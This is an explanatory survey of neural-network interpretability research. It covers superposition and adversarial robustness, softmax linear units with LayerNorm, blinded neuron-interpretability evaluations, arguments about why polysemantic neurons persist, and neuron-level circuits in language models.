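A network can be vulnerable to adversarial examples without any superposition. Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 inputs and a single output score, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each input by 8/255, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, moves the score by 0.96. The classifier has only one output feature, so there is no other feature for it to overlap with. Nayebi and Ganguli started from this common explanation, that small changes to many inputs add up.

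In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues proposed another influential explanation. They argued that images contain non-robust features, patterns that help predict the correct class but that a small perturbation can reverse. A network that learns them is accurate on ordinary images but easy to attack. As evidence, they trained networks on adversarial images labelled with the attacker's target class. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the networks still learned to classify ordinary images correctly. Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations could contain interfering combinations of useful features, so superposition might produce the same result.

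Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature's fragility as a property of the pattern in the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues think it depends on how the network represents that pattern. In the second view, the same feature could be robust if it has its own direction and fragile if its direction overlaps with those of other features.

Both could be partly right. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to combine them in the toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6 to represent robust features and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped no features at two of those levels. On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves fewer features to store.

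However, the set-up makes this outcome almost inevitable. The attacks had a length of roughly 1, a tenth of the average input length, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. An attack could therefore easily overwhelm the weak features, and the network could drop them with little increase in loss. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe are useful for classification, so a real network would be more likely to keep them.

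### The link between robustness and interpretability

Adversarially trained image classifiers often have neurons that are easier to interpret, which is one reason to suspect that robustness and interpretability have a common cause. Gorton and Lewis attribute the easier interpretation to reduced superposition, which allows more neurons to be monosemantic. Bereska and colleagues point out that this can't be the whole explanation if some robust networks gain features. They suggest that adversarial training may instead replace features that people find meaningless with ones closer to human concepts.

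There is also evidence in the other direction, but it often concerns a different kind of interpretability. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) reports that earlier studies disagreed about how interpretability and robustness relate, and finds that training a network to keep its explanations stable under attack could also protect its classifications. A stable explanation shows which parts of an image matter, but individual neurons may still be polysemantic.

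The closest test of networks designed for monosemantic features comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Beyond Interpretability*. They pretrained a ResNet-18 without labels and applied a ReLU to its output features, so that each feature tended to respond to images of a single class. They then trained a linear classifier on these features. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the monosemantic features performed about as well as ordinary ones when the labels were correct. When 90% of the labels were randomly changed, accuracy was 48.1% with the monosemantic features and 34.4% with the ordinary ones. The monosemantic features also did better on images with random noise.

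Zhang and colleagues tried a similar change in a language model, Llama 2 7B Chat, by adding ReLUs to the small matrices trained during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a sentiment task, the model's average score for unsafe responses was 3.5, compared with 7.9 after standard fine-tuning. On a dataset of general instructions, the scores were almost the same (6.0 and 6.1). The researchers measured how many of these matrices' output values were zero, but not whether the model's neurons had become monosemantic.

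None of these tests used adversarial attacks, and robustness to random noise is poor evidence of robustness to an attacker, as the example with 100 features illustrates.

No published study appears to have reduced superposition in a realistic network through its architecture, confirmed the reduction and then attacked the network. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 method that splits neurons into sparser, less polysemantic ones, but they mention no adversarial test of it. TopkConv, a 2021 design that Bereska and colleagues cite as both more interpretable and more robust, may be a partial exception. Its neurons inhibit one another, and competition between neurons can easily mask gradients, as it did in k-winners-take-all, so its robustness would need testing with an attack built for it.

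Bereska and colleagues propose the missing experiment as future work: reduce superposition in a network and test whether it becomes more robust. They suggest softmax linear units, an activation function intended to make neurons monosemantic, as one way to reduce superposition. If interference is a major cause of vulnerability, such a network should resist attacks better than an ordinary network with the same clean accuracy. If fragile patterns in the data matter more, it should be easier to interpret than the ordinary network but about as vulnerable to attacks.

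## Softmax linear units in language models

The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, is the activation function that Bereska and colleagues suggest for that experiment. Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, published it in June 2022, shortly before their work on toy models. They were trying to reverse-engineer language models and had stalled on the feedforward layers, where many neurons seemed polysemantic. They had made almost no progress on the first feedforward layer. They hoped SoLU would make neurons easier to interpret without making the models worse at predicting text.

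### How SoLU makes neurons compete

GELU multiplies each value $x_i$ by approximately $\text{sigmoid}(1.7x_i)$, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that value alone. SoLU uses softmax instead, which turns a whole list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i=x_i\cdot\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

The sum runs over all the neurons in the layer, so a large value in one neuron reduces the shares of all the others. In a layer with only two neurons, where the second has an input of 0, the first neuron's share is $e^{x}/(e^{x}+1)$. This is the sigmoid, and SoLU then gives the same output as SiLU. With more neurons, the competition becomes visible:

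| Input | Softmax shares | SoLU output |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.476, 0.024, 0.476, 0.024) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.948, 0.017, 0.017, 0.017) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

In the first row, the large values almost eliminate the small ones. An input of 4 is four times as large as an input of 1, but its output is 80 times as large. In the second row, a feature that uses a single neuron keeps 95% of its strength, while in the third, a feature that uses all four neurons equally keeps only 25%.

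The last two inputs have different lengths, so a fairer comparison is between (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2), which both have length 4. SoLU shortens the first to 3.79 and the second to 1, while GELU leaves both almost unchanged, at 4.00 and 3.91. Spreading a feature over several neurons therefore loses little of its strength with GELU but most of it with SoLU, so training with SoLU should favour features that each have their own neuron.

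Neuroscientists call this kind of competition lateral inhibition. It resembles a gradual version of k-winners-take-all, without the jumps that mask gradients.

Strong features also weaken each other. In the first row of the table, the two values of 4 each fall to 1.91 because they share the softmax's total weight of 1. SoLU therefore works best when few features are active at once, so it discourages superposition under the same condition that makes superposition most useful to a network.

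### What it cost, and how LayerNorm recovered the loss

In preliminary experiments, replacing the activation function with SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The loss was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues point out that the superposition hypothesis predicts such a loss, because a network that can no longer overlap its features has to represent fewer of them.

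They then added a LayerNorm directly after SoLU. LayerNorm is a standard operation that transformers already use elsewhere. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a layer's values from each value and divides by their standard deviation $s$:

$$\text{LN}(z)_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{z_i-\mu}{s}+\beta_i.$$

Each neuron has its own learned scale $\gamma_i$ and shift $\beta_i$, and software adds a tiny constant to $s$ to avoid dividing by zero. The main experiments used $\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x))$.

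This almost completely removed the drop in performance. Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models with and without SoLU, from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, and converted differences in loss into differences in size. For example, if a SoLU model with 1 billion parameters reached the same loss as an ordinary model with 2 billion, it would count as 2× its real size. Every SoLU model was between 0.95× and 1.05× its real size by this measure, and the largest was 1.01×. In most cases, the losses of the two models differed by at most 0.01, out of a total between 1.6 and 3.

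Neither SoLU models nor ordinary models did consistently better across seven standard tests of language ability. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They took less than 1% longer to train. They used settings chosen for the ordinary models, without adjustment, so the comparison may slightly understate what SoLU can do.

Elhage and colleagues wanted SoLU models to perform well because developers would have little reason to adopt a design that hurt performance. The largest models already cost millions of dollars to train, and a company that used SoLU without LayerNorm would have to spend far more to get an equally good model.

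They had added LayerNorm because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. The scale can become a problem in a wide layer. Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons and all but one have an input of 0. If the remaining neuron has an input of 4, its share is under 2% and its output is 0.07. If its input is 12, its output is 11.8, so tripling the input multiplies the output by almost 170. LayerNorm evens out such differences between input texts.

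However, Elhage and colleagues came to believe that at least part of the improvement came from LayerNorm bringing back features that SoLU had suppressed.

### How suppressed features return

Take a feature that uses two of four neurons. When it is weak, the input to SoLU is (1, 1, 0, 0), and when it is strong, the input is (4, 4, 0, 0). The first two shares are

$$\frac{e}{2e+2}=0.366\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{e^4}{2e^4+2}=0.491,$$

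so SoLU returns (0.366, 0.366, 0, 0) for the weak version and (1.964, 1.964, 0, 0) for the strong one. The strong version is more than five times as large.

Both outputs then go through LayerNorm, here without its learned scale and shift. The weak output has a mean of 0.183. Subtracting it gives (0.183, 0.183, −0.183, −0.183), and dividing by the standard deviation, also 0.183, gives (1, 1, −1, −1). The strong output has a mean and standard deviation of 0.982, and it also becomes (1, 1, −1, −1). The next layer therefore receives the same values in both cases. A researcher who looks at the neurons before LayerNorm would see two faint activations in the weak case and might dismiss them as noise.

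A feature that uses only one neuron doesn't stay larger than one spread across several neurons either. SoLU followed by LayerNorm turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), which has length 2, the same as (1, 1, −1, −1).

The weak feature does disappear if a much stronger one is present. If the third neuron has an input of 6, the results are:

| Input | After SoLU | After SoLU and LayerNorm |
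|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (1, 1, 6, 0) | (0.01, 0.01, 5.91, 0) | (−0.576, −0.576, 1.732, −0.579) |

In the last row, the first two neurons differ from the fourth by only 0.003, where previously they differed by 2. LayerNorm rescales all the neurons together, so it can't restore a feature that a stronger one has outweighed on the same input. This fits Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Upper-tier features have their own neurons and dominate whenever they are active. Lower-tier features are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no upper-tier feature is present.

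The algebra leads to a stranger conclusion. The denominator in softmax is the same for every neuron, and LayerNorm ignores any factor that all the neurons share. Hence

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x))=\text{LN}(x\odot e^{x}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Apart from numerical details, a model with the elementwise function $xe^x$ followed by LayerNorm would make the same predictions and learn the same weights. The softmax denominator, which was supposed to make the neurons compete, affects only the intermediate values that researchers look at. Any effect on what the model learns has to come from the steepness of $xe^x$ and from LayerNorm itself.

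The softmax denominator can also change which texts seem to activate a neuron most strongly. A neuron can have a larger SoLU output on a text where its input is moderate and the other neurons' inputs are low than on a text where its input is higher but several other neurons also have high inputs. Some of the apparent gain in interpretability could therefore come from the researchers' choice to examine neurons before LayerNorm.

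To look for hidden features, Elhage and colleagues compared texts that activated the same neuron at different strengths, before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more of the examples after LayerNorm were unrelated to the neuron's supposed meaning, especially among weak activations. One of the researchers then checked a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", particularly when they describe parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Unrelated texts were much more common after LayerNorm among weak activations.

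This is what one would expect if LayerNorm enlarges features that don't have their own neurons. But the check covered only one neuron, and the researcher knew which examples came from which side of LayerNorm, so his expectations may have influenced the sorting. Elhage and colleagues thought the effect was too striking to come from bias alone.

"Softmax Linear Units" calls SoLU a "double-edged sword" because it makes some features easier to interpret but may make others harder to find than in an ordinary model. Someone who looks only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe that they have understood all the features. Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that constraining one part of a network may not remove the network's incentive to compress information through superposition.

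The recovery in performance is some evidence for the superposition hypothesis, since the models improved once they could overlap features again. Elhage and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial. LayerNorm also corrected the scale, and the researchers did not separate that effect from the effect of overlapping features.

### The blinded study

To test whether SoLU made neurons more interpretable, Elhage and colleagues compared ordinary and SoLU models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They drew 60 neurons at random from each model. Three of the researchers evaluated the neurons without knowing which kind of model each came from.

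For each neuron, an evaluator saw about 20 passages that strongly activated it, with the activating words highlighted in shades of red, and had one to two minutes to look for a common theme. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

| Models | Interpretable neurons, ordinary | Interpretable neurons, SoLU |
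|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 33% | 42% |

In models with up to 40 layers, the gain was about 25 percentage points at every size. With 60 neurons per model, the standard error of such a difference is about 9 points, so four gains of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers, however, the gain was about five neurons out of 60, which could be due to chance.

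Elhage and colleagues did not know why the gain shrank, and their study can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts that a person can't recognise in two minutes, which was the researchers' impression of the largest model. These neurons would still be interpretable but take longer to understand. Alternatively, something about very deep networks or how they train may weaken the effect of SoLU, which would make it a poor choice for the models that matter most.

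To isolate the effect of SoLU, another 16-layer model was trained with the extra LayerNorm but the ordinary activation function. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models. The extra LayerNorm alone may therefore account for a substantial part of the gain, though 60 neurons are too few to say precisely how much.

The evaluators also differed in how strict they were. One, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, found about 20% of neurons interpretable in ordinary models and 60% in SoLU models, while the other two found about 40% and 60%. SoLU might therefore help more under a stricter definition of interpretability, but Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to conclude much from one person's judgments.

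In less systematic exploration, the researchers found SoLU models much easier to work with. Early layers often had neurons that assembled words from tokens, the fragments a language model divides text into. One responded to "ing" when it completed the word "Trending". Three others responded to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, but not in English. Middle layers had more abstract neurons, including one for numbers that count people. In late layers, neurons helped split words back into tokens, for example by predicting "app" after "n" to write "nappies".

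An interpretation of a neuron has better support when researchers also know how the neuron affects the output. In a one-layer model, they can read this directly from the weights. One such model had a neuron that responded to text in base64, an encoding that looks like a random mixture of letters and digits. The neuron's output weights raised the probability of further mixed-case fragments and lowered the probability of common English words, as expected if it represents base64.

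### What the strongest activations leave out

In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had become more pessimistic about their measure. A neuron's strongest activations show only whether it is monosemantic when it activates strongly. They had hoped that this would indicate whether the neuron was monosemantic in general, but later experiments made them doubt this, particularly for designs that aim to make strong activations monosemantic. They now consider the measure a poor guide for experiments on architecture.

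SoLU enlarges strong activations and shrinks weak ones, and the evaluators looked only at the strong ones. A neuron could have one clear meaning in its 20 strongest examples and many other meanings in the thousands of weaker activations that LayerNorm later enlarges. Toy models had already produced neurons like this.

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can seem to explain it convincingly while accounting for only a small part of its effect. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) measured this share in image models. The 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly, about 0.2% of the total, accounted for only 1.5% of its impact. The figure could be different in language models.

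A second flaw is that the evaluation mostly leaves out texts that don't activate the neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that checking an explanation against the most strongly activating inputs measures only recall, the share of activations that the explanation covers. Suppose a neuron responds only to the word "apple". The explanation "words for food" covers every activation and gets a perfect score, although the neuron doesn't respond to "bread" or "cheese". An evaluator would also need to see texts containing those words to detect the error. Elhage and colleagues noted this limitation in their own study, where evaluators saw such counterexamples only when they happened to appear in the same passage.

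The choice of examples can change how interpretable a model's neurons look. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B with the features of transcoders, separate networks that imitate a feedforward layer using a few active features at a time. They measured how easily texts that activate one neuron or feature can be told apart from others. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when they used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they sampled from the whole range. Gemma's neurons thus look fairly monosemantic by the measure used for SoLU, even though nobody designed them to be interpretable.

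*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found a sharper reversal in a small language model with GELU. It used each neuron's weights to predict which tokens would activate the neuron most, then compared these with the tokens that actually did. After a correction for chance, the overlap was nearly 60% for the top 8 of 512 common tokens, but it was worse than chance for the top 256.

The paper attributes this to GELU not preserving the order of its inputs. GELU turns −0.75 into −0.17 and −3 into −0.004, so a token that should activate the neuron less ends up with the higher value. In a comparison model with a sigmoid, which always rises, the overlap hardly fell as the list grew longer. The function $xe^x$ falls until $x=-1$ and then rises, so SoLU models might have the same problem.

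Newer measures cover more of a neuron's behaviour. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each neuron, then scored the explanation by how well a model could predict the neuron's activations from it. It found that training models with different activation functions improved these scores, which supports the general idea behind SoLU using a better measure.

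*Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a language model to describe each neuron from its strongest activations, then tested whether the description could distinguish ten new texts that activated the neuron from ten that didn't. Including texts that don't activate the neuron penalises descriptions that are too broad. But the method chooses the activating texts in proportion to how strongly they activate the neuron, so it still gives little weight to weak activations, where a SoLU model's hidden features would be.

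### Later studies of SoLU models

Most later work on SoLU used small models trained and released by Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the original paper. In January 2023, Nanda described the original measures of polysemanticity as "somewhat limited" in *200 COP in MI Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, a list of open research problems. He invited others to repeat the comparison between SoLU and GELU on his models, find better measures and look for features that return through LayerNorm.

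In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, a hackathon project, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) investigated the last problem. In a one-layer SoLU model, they selected the weakest 10% of activations before LayerNorm, removed the corresponding values after it, and measured the change in the model's loss. If LayerNorm were restoring important features, removing some of these values should have had a surprisingly large effect, but they found none that did. LayerNorm also did not enlarge values more than elsewhere at positions in the text where the feedforward layer mattered but no single neuron stood out.

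These results are only weak evidence against the hypothesis. Bagiński and colleagues worked quickly, did not check their results carefully and regarded the question as unresolved. Their first test was also designed to find individual neurons with a large effect, so it could have missed a feature spread over hundreds of neurons that has only a tiny effect through each one.

In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tried to automatically describe all 18,432 neurons in a six-layer SoLU model. For each neuron, they took the 20 texts that activated it most strongly. A program used half of these texts to identify which words activated the neuron and which words had to come earlier in the text. For example, one neuron responded to "except" after words such as "everyone". The program then predicted where each neuron would activate in its other ten texts.

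Foote and colleagues scored the predictions with F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of predicted activations that occurred) and has a maximum of 1. The average fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last, where neurons respond to more abstract concepts and depend on longer stretches of text. A baseline that only looked up which words had activated the neuron before scored 0.53 in the first layer and 0.27 in the last.

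All the test texts came from the neurons' strongest activations, where a simple description should work best, yet such descriptions often failed even in this model, which was designed for interpretability. However, the method matched particular words, so it would do poorly on a neuron that responds to an abstract concept, even if a person could easily understand that neuron. Foote and colleagues did not test a GELU model, so their results do not show whether SoLU helped.

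They also found polysemantic neurons. One responded to a Dutch phrase containing "betrokken", an English phrase similar to "a fun, over the top", and the Swedish words "kollegers berättigade". These phrases were among those that activated the neuron most strongly, so SoLU had not separated their meanings even where it should work best.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, asked whether SoLU and GELU models contain the same information. They used a trained linear map to connect the early layers of one model to the late layers of another, and measured how much the loss increased. The models had three or four layers and at most 13 million parameters. At every layer, feeding a SoLU model's values into a GELU model increased the loss more than the reverse.

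Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces a layer's capacity, so a GELU model joined to it does not receive everything it needs. If so, SoLU has a drawback that ordinary performance tests don't detect. But GELU models may also be harder to join to any model. When the researchers joined a model to an identical copy of itself, the loss increased more for GELU than for SoLU. They point out that this can't fully explain the increase in loss from joining different kinds of model, because that increase was larger in both directions than the increase from joining two GELU models. It could still explain part of the difference between the two directions.

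*Minor interpretability exploration 2 extending superposition*, an informal survey of activation functions in toy models, describes SoLU as enforcing sparsity, but tested it without the LayerNorm that made SoLU competitive in language models.

Nobody appears to have published the adversarial test that Bereska and colleagues proposed. The version with LayerNorm may not be a good test of their idea, because the features that return through LayerNorm could interfere with each other just as they do in an ordinary network. The version without LayerNorm should have less superposition, but it also performs like a much smaller model, so researchers would have to allow for that in the comparison.

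### Use in current models

No language model released in 2025 or 2026 appears to use SoLU. Makers of closed models rarely publish their activation functions, so some could use SoLU without outsiders knowing, but nothing suggests that any do. Anthropic itself later moved away from architectural solutions to polysemanticity.

SoLU survives as a research tool. One of Nanda's one-layer models, *SoLU_1L512W_C4_Code*, still had about 23,000 downloads a month in 2026.

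Elhage and colleagues showed that SoLU performed as well as the activation function in their own models, which had a standard feedforward layer similar to GPT-3's. They did not compare it with gated layers such as SwiGLU, which have since become the usual choice. A developer who switched from SwiGLU to SoLU might therefore lose some performance, and the gain in interpretability had almost vanished at 50 billion parameters.

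## Why removing superposition still left neurons with several meanings

Anthropic's researchers kept trying to build language models without superposition. They expected such models to perform much worse, but thought that even a poor model would be useful for research if every neuron had one meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why they gave up. In their most extreme experiments, they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, which spreads features over several neurons in overlapping directions, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

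Bricken and colleagues describe the experiments in a few sentences and give no figures, so their case rests mainly on a small worked example. The example shows why training can favour a neuron with two meanings even when superposition is impossible.

### Four features and one neuron

Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off. Each text contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. The model's loss is the usual cross-entropy for language models, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the correct token.

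If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty whenever the neuron is on, at a loss of 0. When the neuron is off, the model can't tell B, C and D apart. The best it can do is give each a probability of ⅓, at a loss of $\ln 3$. This happens in three quarters of texts, so the average loss is

$$\tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82.$$

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two candidates left and gives each a probability of ½. The loss is then $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ on every text. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss because it divides the possibilities more evenly and so passes more information to the rest of the model.

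The advantage grows with the number of features. With 1,000 equally common features, a model without the neuron has a loss of $\ln 1000\approx 6.908$. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the loss falls only to 6.900, because the neuron is almost always off. If it fires for 500 features, the loss falls to 6.215.

### What the argument assumes

The result depends on the loss function. Suppose the model instead minimises squared error, adding up the squared differences between its four predicted probabilities and the correct values of 1 for the right token and 0 for the others:

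| Neuron fires for | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| A, B and C | 0.82 | 0.50 |

With squared error, the monosemantic neuron does as well as the polysemantic one, and it does better (0.50 compared with 0.625) if errors on A's token count double. Bricken and colleagues make the same exception for squared error. They also point out that sparse autoencoders minimise squared error when they reconstruct a layer's values, so the argument doesn't apply to the features that autoencoders learn.

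The example also has too few neurons. With three neurons, of which at most one fires, the model could assign one each to A, B and C and identify D when none fires. The loss would be 0, and every neuron would be monosemantic. The example also depends on the features being equally common. If A appeared in half of all texts and the other features in a sixth each, a neuron that fired only for A would give a loss of 0.55, compared with 0.61 for one that fired for both A and B. A very common feature can therefore get its own neuron, but most features in language are rare.

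Bricken and colleagues argue that architectural changes can't produce *fully* monosemantic language models. Their argument assumes that a model has more useful features than neurons. They also call the architectural approach "more fundamentally non-viable" than they had expected, which is a broader claim than their argument supports. It doesn't rule out designs that make a larger share of neurons readable, as SoLU seemed to do in all but the largest model tested.

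### Toy models with a neuron for each feature

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) had reported a more hopeful result in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, a year before *Towards Monosemanticity*. A fixed random matrix compressed 512 features into a 64-dimensional input, and their toy model had to recover the features from it. Each feature was present with probability 1/64, so an input contained eight on average. The model had a single hidden layer, usually of 1,024 ReLU neurons.

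To measure how monosemantic a neuron was, Jermyn and colleagues presented each feature alone and divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of all its responses. A neuron that responds with 0.8 to one feature and 0.1 to each of two others scores 0.8. They generally required a score above 0.999 to call a neuron monosemantic.

Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and five more had two. At low rates, many neurons each responded to a large share of the features. Because both solutions had the same loss, the one a network reached depended on the course of training.

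The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. Without a bias, interference would make a neuron respond weakly to roughly half of the other features. A bias of −0.3 removes almost all of these responses when the other features appear alone, much as the bias did for the pentagon of five features. The neuron still outputs 0.7 when its own feature is present at full strength.

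Jermyn and colleagues used this pattern to steer training. They started the biases near −1, so low that no neuron fired. Inactive ReLU neurons pass no gradient, so training would have stalled. To prevent this, they added a weak decay that slowly moved the biases towards zero until neurons began to fire. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so it would not distort the final solution. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before.

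The method also worked with GELU, but only if the starting bias was close to −1 and the initial weights were small. SoLU networks behaved so differently that the researchers stopped testing them. Penalizing the neurons' activations gave similar results to the negative biases, but too strong a penalty made the network worse at its task.

Some polysemantic neurons always remained. Networks with 64 input dimensions kept 65 of them, and those with 32 kept 33. Together, these neurons passed on a rough linear copy of the input, which adjusted the network's confidence that each feature was present. The method also required features to be sparse. When an average input contained about twice as many features as it had dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons were left.

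Adding neurons made the networks more monosemantic but required more computation. Each neuron in this model has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so doubling the number of neurons doubles the computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by removing connections at random, but the loss rose so much that ordinary layers did better for the same amount of computation. A language model could need a far larger increase. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each feedforward layer, so if a layer had to represent a million features, giving each one its own neuron would make the layer about 70 times as wide.

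These findings are consistent with the later argument. They show that a network can be polysemantic merely because of how it was trained, but not that better training would be enough to prevent this in a language model. The toy networks minimised squared error, and most had twice as many neurons as features, whereas a language model minimises cross-entropy and may have far more features than neurons.

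### Does monosemanticity help or hurt performance?

Evidence is mixed on whether making neurons monosemantic reduces performance. The four-feature example implies that a monosemantic model wastes some of its neurons' capacity, and SoLU models without LayerNorm performed like much smaller models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* also reports a trade-off between capability and interpretability when most of a model's weights are zero.

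In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, starting with negative biases made no difference to loss with 16 to 128 neurons. It raised loss slightly with 256 to 512 neurons and lowered it slightly with more than 512, the number of features. In a second task, which required the absolute value of each feature, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss. Zhang and colleagues also found an advantage in image classifiers, where monosemantic features were more robust when most of the training labels were wrong.

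Differences in capacity explain much of the disagreement. Monosemanticity reduces performance little when a network has spare neurons, and it may help when the training data are noisy. But a language model's developer could use spare neurons to represent more features, so the relevant comparison is between models that need the same amount of computation. None of these studies shows that making a language model more monosemantic lowers its loss when computation is held equal.

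Mixture-of-experts models may partly solve this problem. They use only a few of their expert layers for each token, so they can have many more neurons without a matching increase in computation. Herbst, Wermter and Lee, in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary feedforward layers. The difference grew as models used a smaller share of their experts at a time. Developers adopted this design for efficiency, so the gain in interpretability did not require sacrificing performance.

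### When two meanings share a word

Measures of polysemanticity can also be misleading. A neuron that fires for "bank" in texts about both money and rivers may be detecting the word rather than representing two meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, tested how often this happens. They took 407 words with several senses from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled the sense of each word. They compared which neurons responded to pairs of sentences that shared the word, the meaning, both or neither.

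In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. In the largest, Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. To compare models, Ait Hou and Hwa divide this difference by the full range of overlap:

$$R=\frac{O_{\text{word only}}-O_{\text{meaning only}}}{O_{\text{both}}-O_{\text{neither}}}.$$

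A positive $R$ means the word matters more than its meaning. $R$ was 0.45 for Llama 2 70B. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers as the model disambiguated the word.

The measured values of $R$ fit a simpler account than Ait Hou and Hwa's, in which the overlap comes from the input, where every sense of a word starts with the same values, and later layers gradually reduce it. Ait Hou and Hwa say that the effect does not simply come from the input, but by their own test, $R$ would then have to be higher inside the model than for the input. The input values were between 0.71 and 0.88, higher than in Llama 2 70B and most of the range in GPT-2.

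The problem also affects sparse autoencoders. Between 18% and 36% of the autoencoder features active on these words responded about equally to both senses. An autoencoder with four times as many features had nearly the same share, so having too few features is probably not the reason. However, not all such features detect words. One responded similarly to both senses of 232 words, but it was active on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature active that often will respond to both senses of most words, whatever it represents.

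In GPT-2, correcting for the confound reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the neurons that a standard measure had labelled polysemantic. Ait Hou and Hwa consider this a lower bound, because they corrected only for the 50 clearest word detectors for each word. Even so, repeated words seem to explain some, but not most, of the apparent polysemanticity.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Several studies from 2026 suggest that polysemanticity is less of an obstacle than researchers had thought. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes it as a major challenge that undermines attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The effort to make neurons monosemantic is likewise based on the assumption that researchers can't do much with the neurons of ordinary models.

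In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, small sets of components that account for a particular behaviour. The model's main task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, set all but the highest-ranked to their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained.

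About 200 neurons, counted separately for each position in the sentence, preserved nearly all of it. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller or more accurate. Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because researchers examined the feedforward layer's output, after the final matrix has mixed the neurons. Measuring each neuron's value before this mixing made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the privileged basis that the activation function creates. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap between neuron and autoencoder circuits.

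They also traced how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this one, they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions. These 23 neurons formed groups for ideas such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state. But choosing the 23 neurons relied on human judgement, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

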